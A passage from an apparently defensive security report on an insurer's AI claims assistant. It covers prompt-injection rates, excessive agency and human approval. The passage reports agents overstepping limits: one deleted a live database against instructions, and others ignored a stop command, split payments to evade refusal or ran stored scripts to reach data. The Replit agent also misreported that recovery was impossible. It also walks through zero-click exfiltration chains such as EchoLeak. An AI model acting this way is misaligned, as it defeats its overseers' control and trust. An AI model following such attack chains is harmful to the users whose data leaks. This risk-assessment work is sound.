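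Models also have some resistance of their own. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the assistant's conversation before they wrote an attack, which real attackers usually cannot do. Newer and probably more resistant models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

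A low rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try again for free. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding with each email (p = 0.5%), the formula gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 emails. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, which show that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. At that rate, the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a vendor's figure for one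 setting does not carry over to another.

An assessor should count a mailbox as untrusted content even if it is filtered. Willison dismisses products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. That is too harsh if it means filters are useless, because a good one stops careless attackers and makes attacks harder for the rest.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official number CVE-2025-32711, shows how data can leave through an assistant that appears to have no way of sending it. Copilot could not send emails on its own. Researchers at the company Aim Security nevertheless got data out, in a chain that Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct:

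1. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business text. Microsoft's injection filter does not flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search retrieves the email and places it in the model's input next to internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains sensitive details from the internal material. A second filter, which should remove outside links, misses this one because of its format.
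4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically. A security policy blocks unknown websites, but the address leads through a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allows.
5. The Teams service requests the image from the outsider's server. The request contains the details, and the outsider can read them in the server's log.

The employee never has to open the email or click anything, which is why researchers call this a zero-click attack. Delegated identity would not have prevented it, because Copilot read only what the employee could read.

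Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that users didn't need to do anything further. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

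Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. The word "first" is doubtful, because Willison (2025) regarded EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

### Egress paths that reviewers miss

A reviewer who looked only for a "send" tool would have found no way for data to leave Copilot. Data can leave in many other ways, and several of them do not look like communication.

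| Egress path | How data can leave | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Links | The answer contains a link with data in its address, and the user clicks it | An early stage of EchoLeak |
| Images | The user's program loads an image from such an address without a click | EchoLeak, ReLeak |
| Allowed services | A trusted service passes the request on to the attacker | EchoLeak |
| Saved files | A link to a saved file carries the data | ReLeak |
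| Code | Code that the assistant runs contacts an outside server | ReLeak |
| The provider's browser | The assistant visits the attacker's page from the provider's servers | ShadowLeak |
| Connectors that can write | The assistant copies private data to a place outsiders can read | The GitHub connector |

Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), published for the security vendor Cato Networks on 3 December, describes three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks. In one attack, data left even though Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the environment where Copilot runs code. An assessor should test such a block rather than rely on its description.

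*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against these attacks, but the dates of the reported flaws support its complaint. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) had already reported a different Copilot flaw, which exposed company files and login codes through Microsoft's own search engine. Vendors usually repair a leak by blocking the route that researchers used, and attackers can then look for another.

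ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the tool find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so a company watching its own computers and network might see nothing.

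Data can also leave through ordinary business functions. If payments include a free-text reference, the assistant could pay the attacker one euro and write someone's diagnosis in the reference. If customers can read notes on their claims online, the assistant could reveal one customer's details by adding them to another customer's claim. An assessor can test each path with invented data and a server that the organisation controls, and also check whether the organisation's monitoring detects the leak.

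### Removing a property from the claims assistant

The claims assistant has all three properties, so under the Rule of Two it should not work without supervision. Yet it needs no approval to email anyone or to make small payments. The insurer could try to remove any of the three properties.

| Property to remove | What the insurer would change | Main cost | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
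| Untrusted content | An ordinary program extracts fixed fields from invoices, and the model never sees the emails | The assistant can no longer read complaints or accident reports | False invoices, and hostile text in stored documents |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The assistant loses the database, the documents and the payment system | It can no longer process claims | Little of importance |
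| Changes of state and external communication | The assistant prepares emails, edits and payments, and a clerk carries them out | Clerks' time | Misleading answers and drafts, and leaks through links or images unless the insurer blocks them |

Accepting email only from known senders, as in the first Email-Bot design, would be an easy way to reduce untrusted content, but it suits an insurer badly because new garages and injured strangers have to be able to write. A known address also doesn't guarantee that an email is safe. Alhindi's test email came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the mailbox. Extracting fixed fields works better for invoices, but it does not work for a customer's account of an accident, because a person or a system has to read the text.

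The insurer could handle those letters in a separate session with no tools and no access to private records. That session should pass on only fixed values, such as a claim number and a type of request. If it passed on a free-text summary, the summary could contain a hostile instruction, as happened between Alhindi's agents.

Without private data, the assistant would have nothing to do. Limiting each session to one claim is far less disruptive and would reduce a leak from thousands of files to one. This limit doesn't count under the Rule of Two, because one medical report is still private data. An assessor should still give credit for it, because the number of people affected matters to those people and to the insurer.

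Sending every email and payment to a clerk for review would satisfy the rule, but it would probably not work in practice because two clerks already handle 400 requests per working day. The insurer can avoid much of the extra work by restricting recipients instead. Software outside the model could allow emails only to addresses on the open claim and payments only to garages the insurer has already registered.

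A hostile email could get around this restriction because the claims assistant can edit claim records. The email could have the assistant add the attacker's address to the claim and then send the documents there. Alhindi's coordinating agent made the same kind of change when it replaced a supplier's bank account. The insurer would have to stop the assistant from editing email addresses and payment details. These probably change rarely enough for clerks to handle the edits themselves.

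Restricting recipients also works best when each session is limited to one claim. Otherwise, a dishonest customer with a genuine claim could receive other customers' files at an approved address. With both restrictions, customers could mostly obtain only documents about their own claims. Motor claims are an exception because they often have two opposing sides, and the driver who caused an accident should not receive the injured person's medical report. For those claims, the software would need to check whether each recipient is allowed to see each document.

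Such limits would make data theft much harder but would do less to protect the insurer's money. In Alhindi's tests on AgentDojo, giving an agent only the tools its task needed cut successful attacks from 48% to 7%. Every attack that still succeeded used a tool the task required, and about half used the payment tool to send money to the attacker. Restricting payments to a list of registered garages would block most of these payments, but a registered garage could still send false invoices for €499 each.

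## Which actions the assistant can take and how much harm each can do

To compare the harms the claims assistant could do, an assessor needs a complete list of its possible actions and an estimate of the harm from each. One false invoice from a registered garage costs the insurer at most €499, but hundreds of them cost far more. A hostile email that made the assistant overwrite claim records could do damage that no repayment would cover.

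### Excessive agency

Excessive agency is the usual term for an assistant having more power than its work requires. The term comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks in software. In August, OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

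OWASP defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever the cause, such as a hostile email or the model's own mistake. OWASP traces the weakness to too much functionality, permission or autonomy. Its current edition keeps these three causes, and *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, gives an example of each.

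| Cause | OWASP's example | The claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Too much functionality | A tool chosen for reading documents can also change and delete them | Its email tool accepts any address, though most replies go to people on the claim |
| Too much permission | A tool that only reads data uses a database account that can also insert, update and delete | Its account opens 200,000 documents, though a typical clerk may open 20,000 |
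| Too much autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation | It pays up to €500 without approval and has no daily cap |

The split is useful because each cause has its own remedy. OWASP's example resembles Meta's Email-Bot, except that the assistant only needs to summarise emails. Its plugin can also send them, so a hostile email could make the assistant forward the inbox. The developer could prevent this by choosing a plugin that only reads emails, signing in with read-only permission, or requiring the user to press "send".

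Any of these would stop the theft in the example, but they are not equally strong. The mail service enforces the read-only permission, so the permission holds whichever tool the assistant uses. If the plugin is read-only but the account is unrestricted, the assistant might still find another way to send email. The "send" button protects the user only if they read the draft.

Some evidence supports the new ranking. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. A vote of practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Excessive agency ranks high in both the vote and the incident data.

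Votes and incident counts differ sharply on prompt injection, which is first on the list but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, though the same argument could defend almost any fear against contrary data. Misinformation has many recorded incidents but received few votes. A model's wrong answer can lead to a harmful action if it triggers a tool call, so an assessor should also consider the harm an assistant could do with no attacker involved.

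### Listing actions from tools and credentials

The insurer might describe its assistant's purpose as "handling claims" without mentioning that the assistant can email any address in the world. Goel calls the gap between an assistant's purpose and its powers a capability–intent mismatch. In one of Goel's tests, an agent needed only to read and write files and had tools for both, but it also had a tool for running commands on the computer. Its behaviour went beyond the task in four of ten runs. An assessor should assume that an assistant may use any power it has.

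The inventory of actions therefore starts from the software:

1. **Tools.** List every function of every tool the model can call, including functions the job does not need. Look for leftovers, such as a plugin that developers tried and replaced but never removed.
2. **Credentials.** For each tool, find the account it uses and list everything that account may do in the other system.
3. **Environment.** Check which commands the assistant can run on its own machine, which keys it can read there and which networks it can contact.
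4. **Consequences.** Follow each action to whatever it sets off in other systems.

The last step can reveal powers that do not appear under the assistant's own account. Goel describes a development agent that runs in a restricted environment but can start the company's automated process for building and releasing software. That process has credentials for the live systems, so the agent can use it to release software that it could not release from its own environment.

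An insurer could have the same problem. Suppose another program pays every claim whose status changes to "approved". The claims assistant can edit claim records, so it could trigger a payment of €20,000 without using its payment tool, and the €500 limit would not apply. An inventory that described this privilege as "edits records" would greatly understate what the assistant can do.

### An action that no tool offered

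Even a complete list of an assistant's tools can miss actions it can take. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of connecting a model to business software. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage IT support and other internal requests. They gave agents 729 tasks on test copies of three platforms, including 330 on ServiceNow, and repeated the comparison with four models from early 2026.

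One type of agent had a fixed set of tools, each for a narrow operation such as creating an incident report. Another worked in a web browser. A third, the terminal agent, typed commands and could send any request to the platform's API, the interface other programs use to communicate with the platform.

On ServiceNow, the fixed-tool agent had 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 tasks needed operations that none of them covered. It completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. On 12 tasks, it created a "script include", a piece of code stored on the ServiceNow server, and ran it there with the privileges of the agent's account to reach data that no tool exposed. There was no attacker, and the tasks did not ask for such a workaround.

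The tool for script includes, one of the 83, belongs under "run code", though an assessor skimming the list might class it as a write action because it creates a record. "Run code" also covers any other tool that can save something another system will later execute, such as a scheduled job, a workflow rule or a spreadsheet macro.

The finding also makes the account an assistant uses more important than its list of tools. Bechard and colleagues treat the credential as the main point of control. In one set of ServiceNow runs, their terminal agent used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, in 97.3% of its tool calls. If a company blocked every other command, the agent could still use the entire API. Limiting the account's rights would restrict the agent whichever command it ran.

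The number of tools listed in an inventory is a poor guide to how much an assistant can do. In the researchers' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of all tasks with a single general tool for sending API requests, compared with 32.9% with the fixed tool sets.

Narrow tools still have the advantage of limiting what the model can put into a request, and their logs are easier to read than a series of typed commands. On tasks that asked only for information, the fixed-tool agent made changes in 2 of 466 cases and the terminal agent in 9 of 465. In one of these tasks, the user wanted to read an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token. Replacing a token can cut off anyone using the old one.

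These results come from simple tasks without hostile instructions, and the paper argues in favour of terminal agents. The 12 cases show that an assistant can find such a route during ordinary work, which is enough reason to test for it, but they do not show how often this would happen in other software.

The insurer could run this test without the model. A tester would sign in to a copy of the insurer's systems with the claims assistant's account and try to delete a claim, export a whole table and save a script. Any action that succeeds goes into the inventory, even if the assistant has no tool for it.

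### The confused deputy

An inventory should also record who can cause each action. A confused deputy is a trusted program that somebody with fewer rights tricks into using its authority for them. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, explains the problem with an invented procurement agent. The directorate wrote this guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The scenario unfolds as follows:

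1. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it introduces the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Nobody had considered this tool a serious risk.
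4. Through carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do.
5. The logs show a trusted agent using its own account. The entries look legitimate, so the organisation takes longer to notice.

The financial system checks only the agent's account, as the document store did when the claims assistant fetched a doctor's report for a clerk. The minor tool was dangerous because its output reached a powerful agent. An assessor should therefore rate a tool both by what it can do and by the privileges of the assistant that reads its output.

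An attacker can exploit a confused deputy without any hacking. In another of the directorate's scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, using its own permissions to delete logs that the employee had no right to delete.

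An inventory of actions should list log deletion separately, because it can destroy the evidence of every other action. The insurer should check whether the claims assistant's account can alter or remove its own logs.

The claims assistant could become a confused deputy in the same way. A clerk who is allowed to view claims but not pay them could ask it to pay €500, and a stranger with no rights in the insurer's systems could try the same by email. For each action, the assessor can list the people who could get the assistant to perform it but aren't allowed to perform it themselves. Everyone on that list is a potential source of misuse.

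### Rating each action

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and how easily the organisation can reverse them. Recording each action's type, reversibility, speed and how widely its effects could spread helps in assessing the harm it could do.

*Reversibility* depends on whether the organisation can restore the earlier state before the change hurts anyone. A clerk can correct a wrong bank account number in seconds, but money sent to the wrong account may never come back. Restoring a record also requires a copy of the old value. The claims assistant's logs do not keep tool arguments, so the insurer would need a change history in the database or a recent backup.

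*Blast radius* is the number of people, records or systems that one wrong action or one compromised assistant can affect. One wrong edit might change a single claim, but a compromised assistant could edit every claim its account can open.

*Speed* covers how often the assistant can repeat an action and how soon the action takes effect. The claims assistant might make ten payments a minute if nothing slowed it down.

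| Type of action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Nobody can make a person forget what they have seen | Up to 200,000 documents, 3,000 with medical data | Many documents in one search |
| Write | Good if the insurer has the old values | One claim per edit, but possibly every claim in total | Immediate, and other systems may act on the change |
| Send | Poor once the email has left the insurer | Everyone whose data the email contains | Immediate |
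| Pay | Uncertain, since banks recover only some payments | Up to €500 per payment, with no limit on the total | Ten payments a minute |
| Delete | Depends on backups that the account cannot delete | Unknown until the insurer tests the account | One command may remove many records |
| Run code | Depends on what the code does | Everything the account can reach | As fast as the server runs it |

The claims assistant has no tool for deleting records or running code. The rows for both actions stay in the table until the insurer has tested the assistant's database account, because an account that can edit records may also be able to delete them.

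Actions of the same type can do very different amounts of harm. Adding a note to a claim and changing a customer's bank account details are both writes, but the second could send a settlement to a thief. An assessor should list actions of one type separately when their consequences differ this much.

Small changes can also cause serious harm indirectly. The directorate gives the example of an agent that has to maximize a system's uptime. It might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. An administrator could turn them back on with one click, but an attacker may have broken in by then.

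### Replit and Binance

An assistant's privileges can turn a fault or a break-in into a large loss. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding assistant from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, even though he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

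In this incident, the assistant had access to delete live data during development work, and nothing outside the model enforced Lemkin's instruction. The assistant also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. To find out whether an action can be reversed, an assessor should restore a backup as a test and never rely on the assistant's own answer.

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as Betz (2026) reports in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*. The exchange's own AI tool was one link in the attack. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the sequence from Binance's account:

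1. In September the attackers invited a Binance engineer to a fake job interview and gave him an "assignment" to download onto his work computer. It contained malicious code.
2. On 20 October they used his computer to access an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on Binance's wallet systems.
3. On one of those computers they found a token, a type of digital key, that allowed its holder to deploy new software.
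4. On 29 October they used the stolen credentials to deploy their own software and start the theft. Five wallets sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the attackers within four minutes. Other wallets sent two more currencies.

The token is the clearest example of a privilege that made the theft possible. The AI tool's role is less certain. Binance's account shows that the attackers used it to get from one employee's computer to two others, but not which permissions it had or whether they had to deceive a model. They may have tricked the tool into misusing its own permissions, making it a "confused deputy", or they may have used functions that were open to the engineer. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

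The AI tool gave the attackers a route to people whose computers held more powerful credentials, so the harm it could lead to included anything the attackers could do with those credentials. An assessor who asked only whether the tool could move cryptocurrency might have rated it as low risk.

Binance had a chance to discover the attackers in the nine days between their use of the AI tool and the theft. Once the XRP transfers began, four minutes was probably too little time for a person to notice, investigate and intervene.

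### The exposure formula

A simple formula estimates how much an assistant could lose through repeated actions before somebody stops it:

exposure = value per action × rate × time to detection

For the claims assistant, the largest payment without approval is €500. At ten payments a minute, an hour without detection would cost

€500 × 10 per minute × 60 minutes = €300,000

The insurer's rule that clerks approve larger payments would not help, because each of the 600 payments is within the limit. A daily cap of €20,000 would stop the assistant after 40 payments, or four minutes.

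Each figure in the formula should reflect what the system permits. The value is the highest possible payment, even if most invoices are for €150. The rate should come from a test with several sessions running at once, since normal use is much slower than an attack. The time should run until somebody has stopped the payments, because an unread alert does not limit the loss.

If an attack began on Friday evening and went unnoticed over the weekend, for 60 hours, the formula would give a loss of €18 million. The insurer's account would probably run out of money first, or its bank would intervene, but neither is a reliable safeguard. With the cap, the same attack could cost up to €80,000, because it would span four calendar days.

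The formula treats rate and time to detection as independent, and in practice they are not. A sudden burst of 600 payments is easy to notice. A dishonest garage that sent ten false invoices for €499 every day might escape attention for 90 days and collect

€499 × 10 per day × 90 days = €449,100

This is more than the fast attack would take in an hour, and it never comes near the daily cap. The insurer would need to check invoices against repairs to detect it.

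Rate limits can reduce the damage from fast attacks. OWASP notes that they leave more time to discover excessive agency before the damage becomes serious, though they do not prevent it. If the assistant were limited to one payment a minute, an attack that went undetected for an hour would cost the insurer €30,000 instead of €300,000.

The same calculation works for data if the assessor counts documents instead of euros. Suppose a hostile email made the claims assistant send ten emails a minute, each with ten medical documents attached. The assistant would send out all 3,000 documents in half an hour. A cap on payments would not prevent this, and detecting the attack after an hour would be too late to protect any of the documents.

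For a single destructive action, such as deleting a database, the rate of actions hardly matters because the first one does most of the damage. Faster detection would mainly reduce the amount of new work the insurer had to redo. The loss would depend on whether the assistant's account could delete the database and on how recent a backup the insurer had outside that account's reach.

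## When human approval gives effective control

The claims assistant cannot pay more than €500 without approval from one of two clerks. This requirement prevents a loss only if the clerk recognises a wrong payment and refuses it, so an assessor has to find out how often the clerks do this.

Human approval gives effective control only when the approver has information about the action, time to judge it, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to stop or undo the action before it does harm. For example, even an experienced clerk with plenty of time can't judge a request that reads only "Pay invoice, €1,850".

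People can intervene before an action, while the assistant is working, or afterwards.

| | Approval before | Monitoring during | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The request shows the payee, the amount and the reason | A live view shows each action | Records show what the assistant did |
| Time | The clerk can check the claim before deciding | The person can react before the harm spreads | The insurer can still reverse the action |
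| Skill | The clerk knows what a valid claim looks like | The person recognises an unusual pattern | The reviewer can find and repair the error |
| Authority | The clerk may refuse | The person can suspend the assistant | The reviewer can recall a payment or restore a record |

Monitoring fails if the harm spreads faster than a person can react, as it probably did in the four minutes of XRP transfers at Binance. Reviewing actions afterwards gives control only over those that somebody can still reverse. A clerk who reads yesterday's sent emails may discover a leak but can't undo it. If the software held small payments and outgoing emails until five o'clock, a clerk could check the day's list and stop any of them before they went out, though customers would wait a few hours longer.

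The authority to refuse an action can also be weaker than it looks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route after a person refuses permission. If a clerk refused a payment of €900, the claims assistant could make two payments of €450, neither of which needs approval. A refusal should therefore block all further payments on that claim until a person releases them.

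The assistant's off-switch must also work outside the model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. An off-switch that withdraws the assistant's credentials works even if the model ignores a command to stop.

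### Five levels of autonomy

Assessors often use a single level to describe human control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the assistant does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks | The user runs the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | The user can edit its work or take over at any time |
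| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | The user can comment, pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | The user approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything alone | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The claims assistant is at level 4 for payments above €500. For smaller payments, emails and edits, it is at level 5 if the insurer has an off-switch.

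Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. But the design sets only the intended level. If the clerks approve everything without reading it, large payments are in effect at level 5 as well. Feng and colleagues list this danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at level 4.

The difference matters when an assessor uses the level to rate risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has the assessor select one of the five levels, and treats levels 3 and 4 as medium risk and level 5 as high. An assessor who relied on the insurer's procedures would select level 4 for large payments, even if the clerks approved them with little attention.

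Feng and colleagues propose testing a claimed level by running the assistant without any help, then adding human involvement until it completes enough of its tasks. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. This test measures how much help the assistant needs rather than how much control people have. An incompetent assistant that never asked permission could be assigned a low level because it needed so much help.

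### How people change the level

Human approval can give less control in practice than on paper, partly because users can turn it off. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

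Standing permissions have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any command. Another 43% had a rule that allowed a whole programming language, such as Python. Such a rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

Users' approval choices may be weak evidence of how much they trust the assistant. In pre-screening for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that repeated approvals can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

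*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them, and in 80 reports the agent's actions had been approved automatically. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so the figures cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

Anthropic also found, in a result that favours oversight, that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users replace approval with monitoring and step in when needed. That is plausible, but only some interruptions relate to preventing harm. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too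 much. Users who approve everything in advance also have more unfinished work to interrupt.

An assessor should therefore inspect the settings people actually use. If the clerks' screen had a button for approving all future invoices from a garage, the assessor would need to know how many garages the clerks had already approved in this way.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with too many requests. Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the company's August article. These rates do not prove fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

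Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

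The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so programmers at work might do better. Anthropic also used the results to promote automatic review. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a warning for any job in which one person handles hundreds of requests a day.

It may be better to ask users to approve a plan than to approve each action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of individual requests. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also exercised control by setting limits in advance and planning the task with the agent. A plan is easier to judge than the fortieth command needed to carry it out. But approving a plan gives no protection if a hostile email later changes what the assistant does.

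Automation bias means trusting a machine's output too readily, and it can occur without fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it failed a visible check, and in the rest it had a defect that the visible checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

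Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Time and skill both made a difference:

- They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Finding and fixing a defect itself takes time, so extra care explains only part of this gap.
- Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. There were only six or seven people in the first and last groups. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

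Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. A clerk's assurance that a payment looked right is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked it properly.

Visible failures helped participants resolve silent defects, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved half of the silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. They also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Practice may account for some of this, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and is worth trying.

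### What the reviewer sees

A wrong action can look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

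Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
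| The same facts, with a sentence linking the action to earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing people more information, up to the full log, reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Whether the linking sentence helped further is uncertain, since the adjusted difference from the full log ranged from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work, where nearly all requests are fine.

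Exact details can also be useless if the reviewer cannot interpret them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a reviewer who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in the file to run. For the claims assistant, a good approval request would show the payee's name and account, whether the account had changed recently, and the invoice next to the repair estimate.

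Approval can work reasonably well for people without technical training. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who reviewed each action individually took about eight seconds per action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while 94.1% of the necessary actions went ahead. Their judgement may have been better than the 59.6% suggests, because some of the overreach was harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed.

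Some evidence also supports monitoring. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites designed to manipulate users. Their monitoring improved the results, mostly because they ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. But they found the work demanding and overlooked manipulative features while switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

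### The clerks' 400 requests

The two clerks receive 400 requests per working day, or 200 each. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, which leaves

480 minutes ÷ 200 requests = 2.4 minutes per request

if they do nothing else. That is ample for reading a screen like those in Hossain and colleagues' study. It may be too short for checking an invoice against a claim. If a proper check took six minutes, 400 requests would need 40 hours of work a day, or five clerks without breaks.

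The number of wrong actions that get through is

requests × share that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 1% of the requests are wrong and the clerks catch 70% of those. Both rates are assumptions. Then

400 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.2

wrong actions pass per day, or about 300 in a year of 250 working days. Each could be a payment of thousands of euros, since the €500 limit does not apply to approved payments.

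The result depends heavily on the catch rate. The following table keeps the assumption that 1% are wrong and substitutes rates from the experiments.

| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Wrong actions that pass per day |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Hossain and colleagues, most informative screen | 1.0 |
| 70% | Assumption for the claims assistant | 1.2 |
| 60% | Yan, approval of every action | 1.6 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 2.2 |
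| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2.4 |
| 14% | Anthropic's testers | 3.5 |

None of these people were checking insurance claims, so the table shows only how wide the range is. Clerks also refuse some valid requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 14% of safe requests with the most informative screen. At that rate, the clerks would refuse about 56 valid requests a day and would soon feel pressure to be less strict.

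### Measuring control

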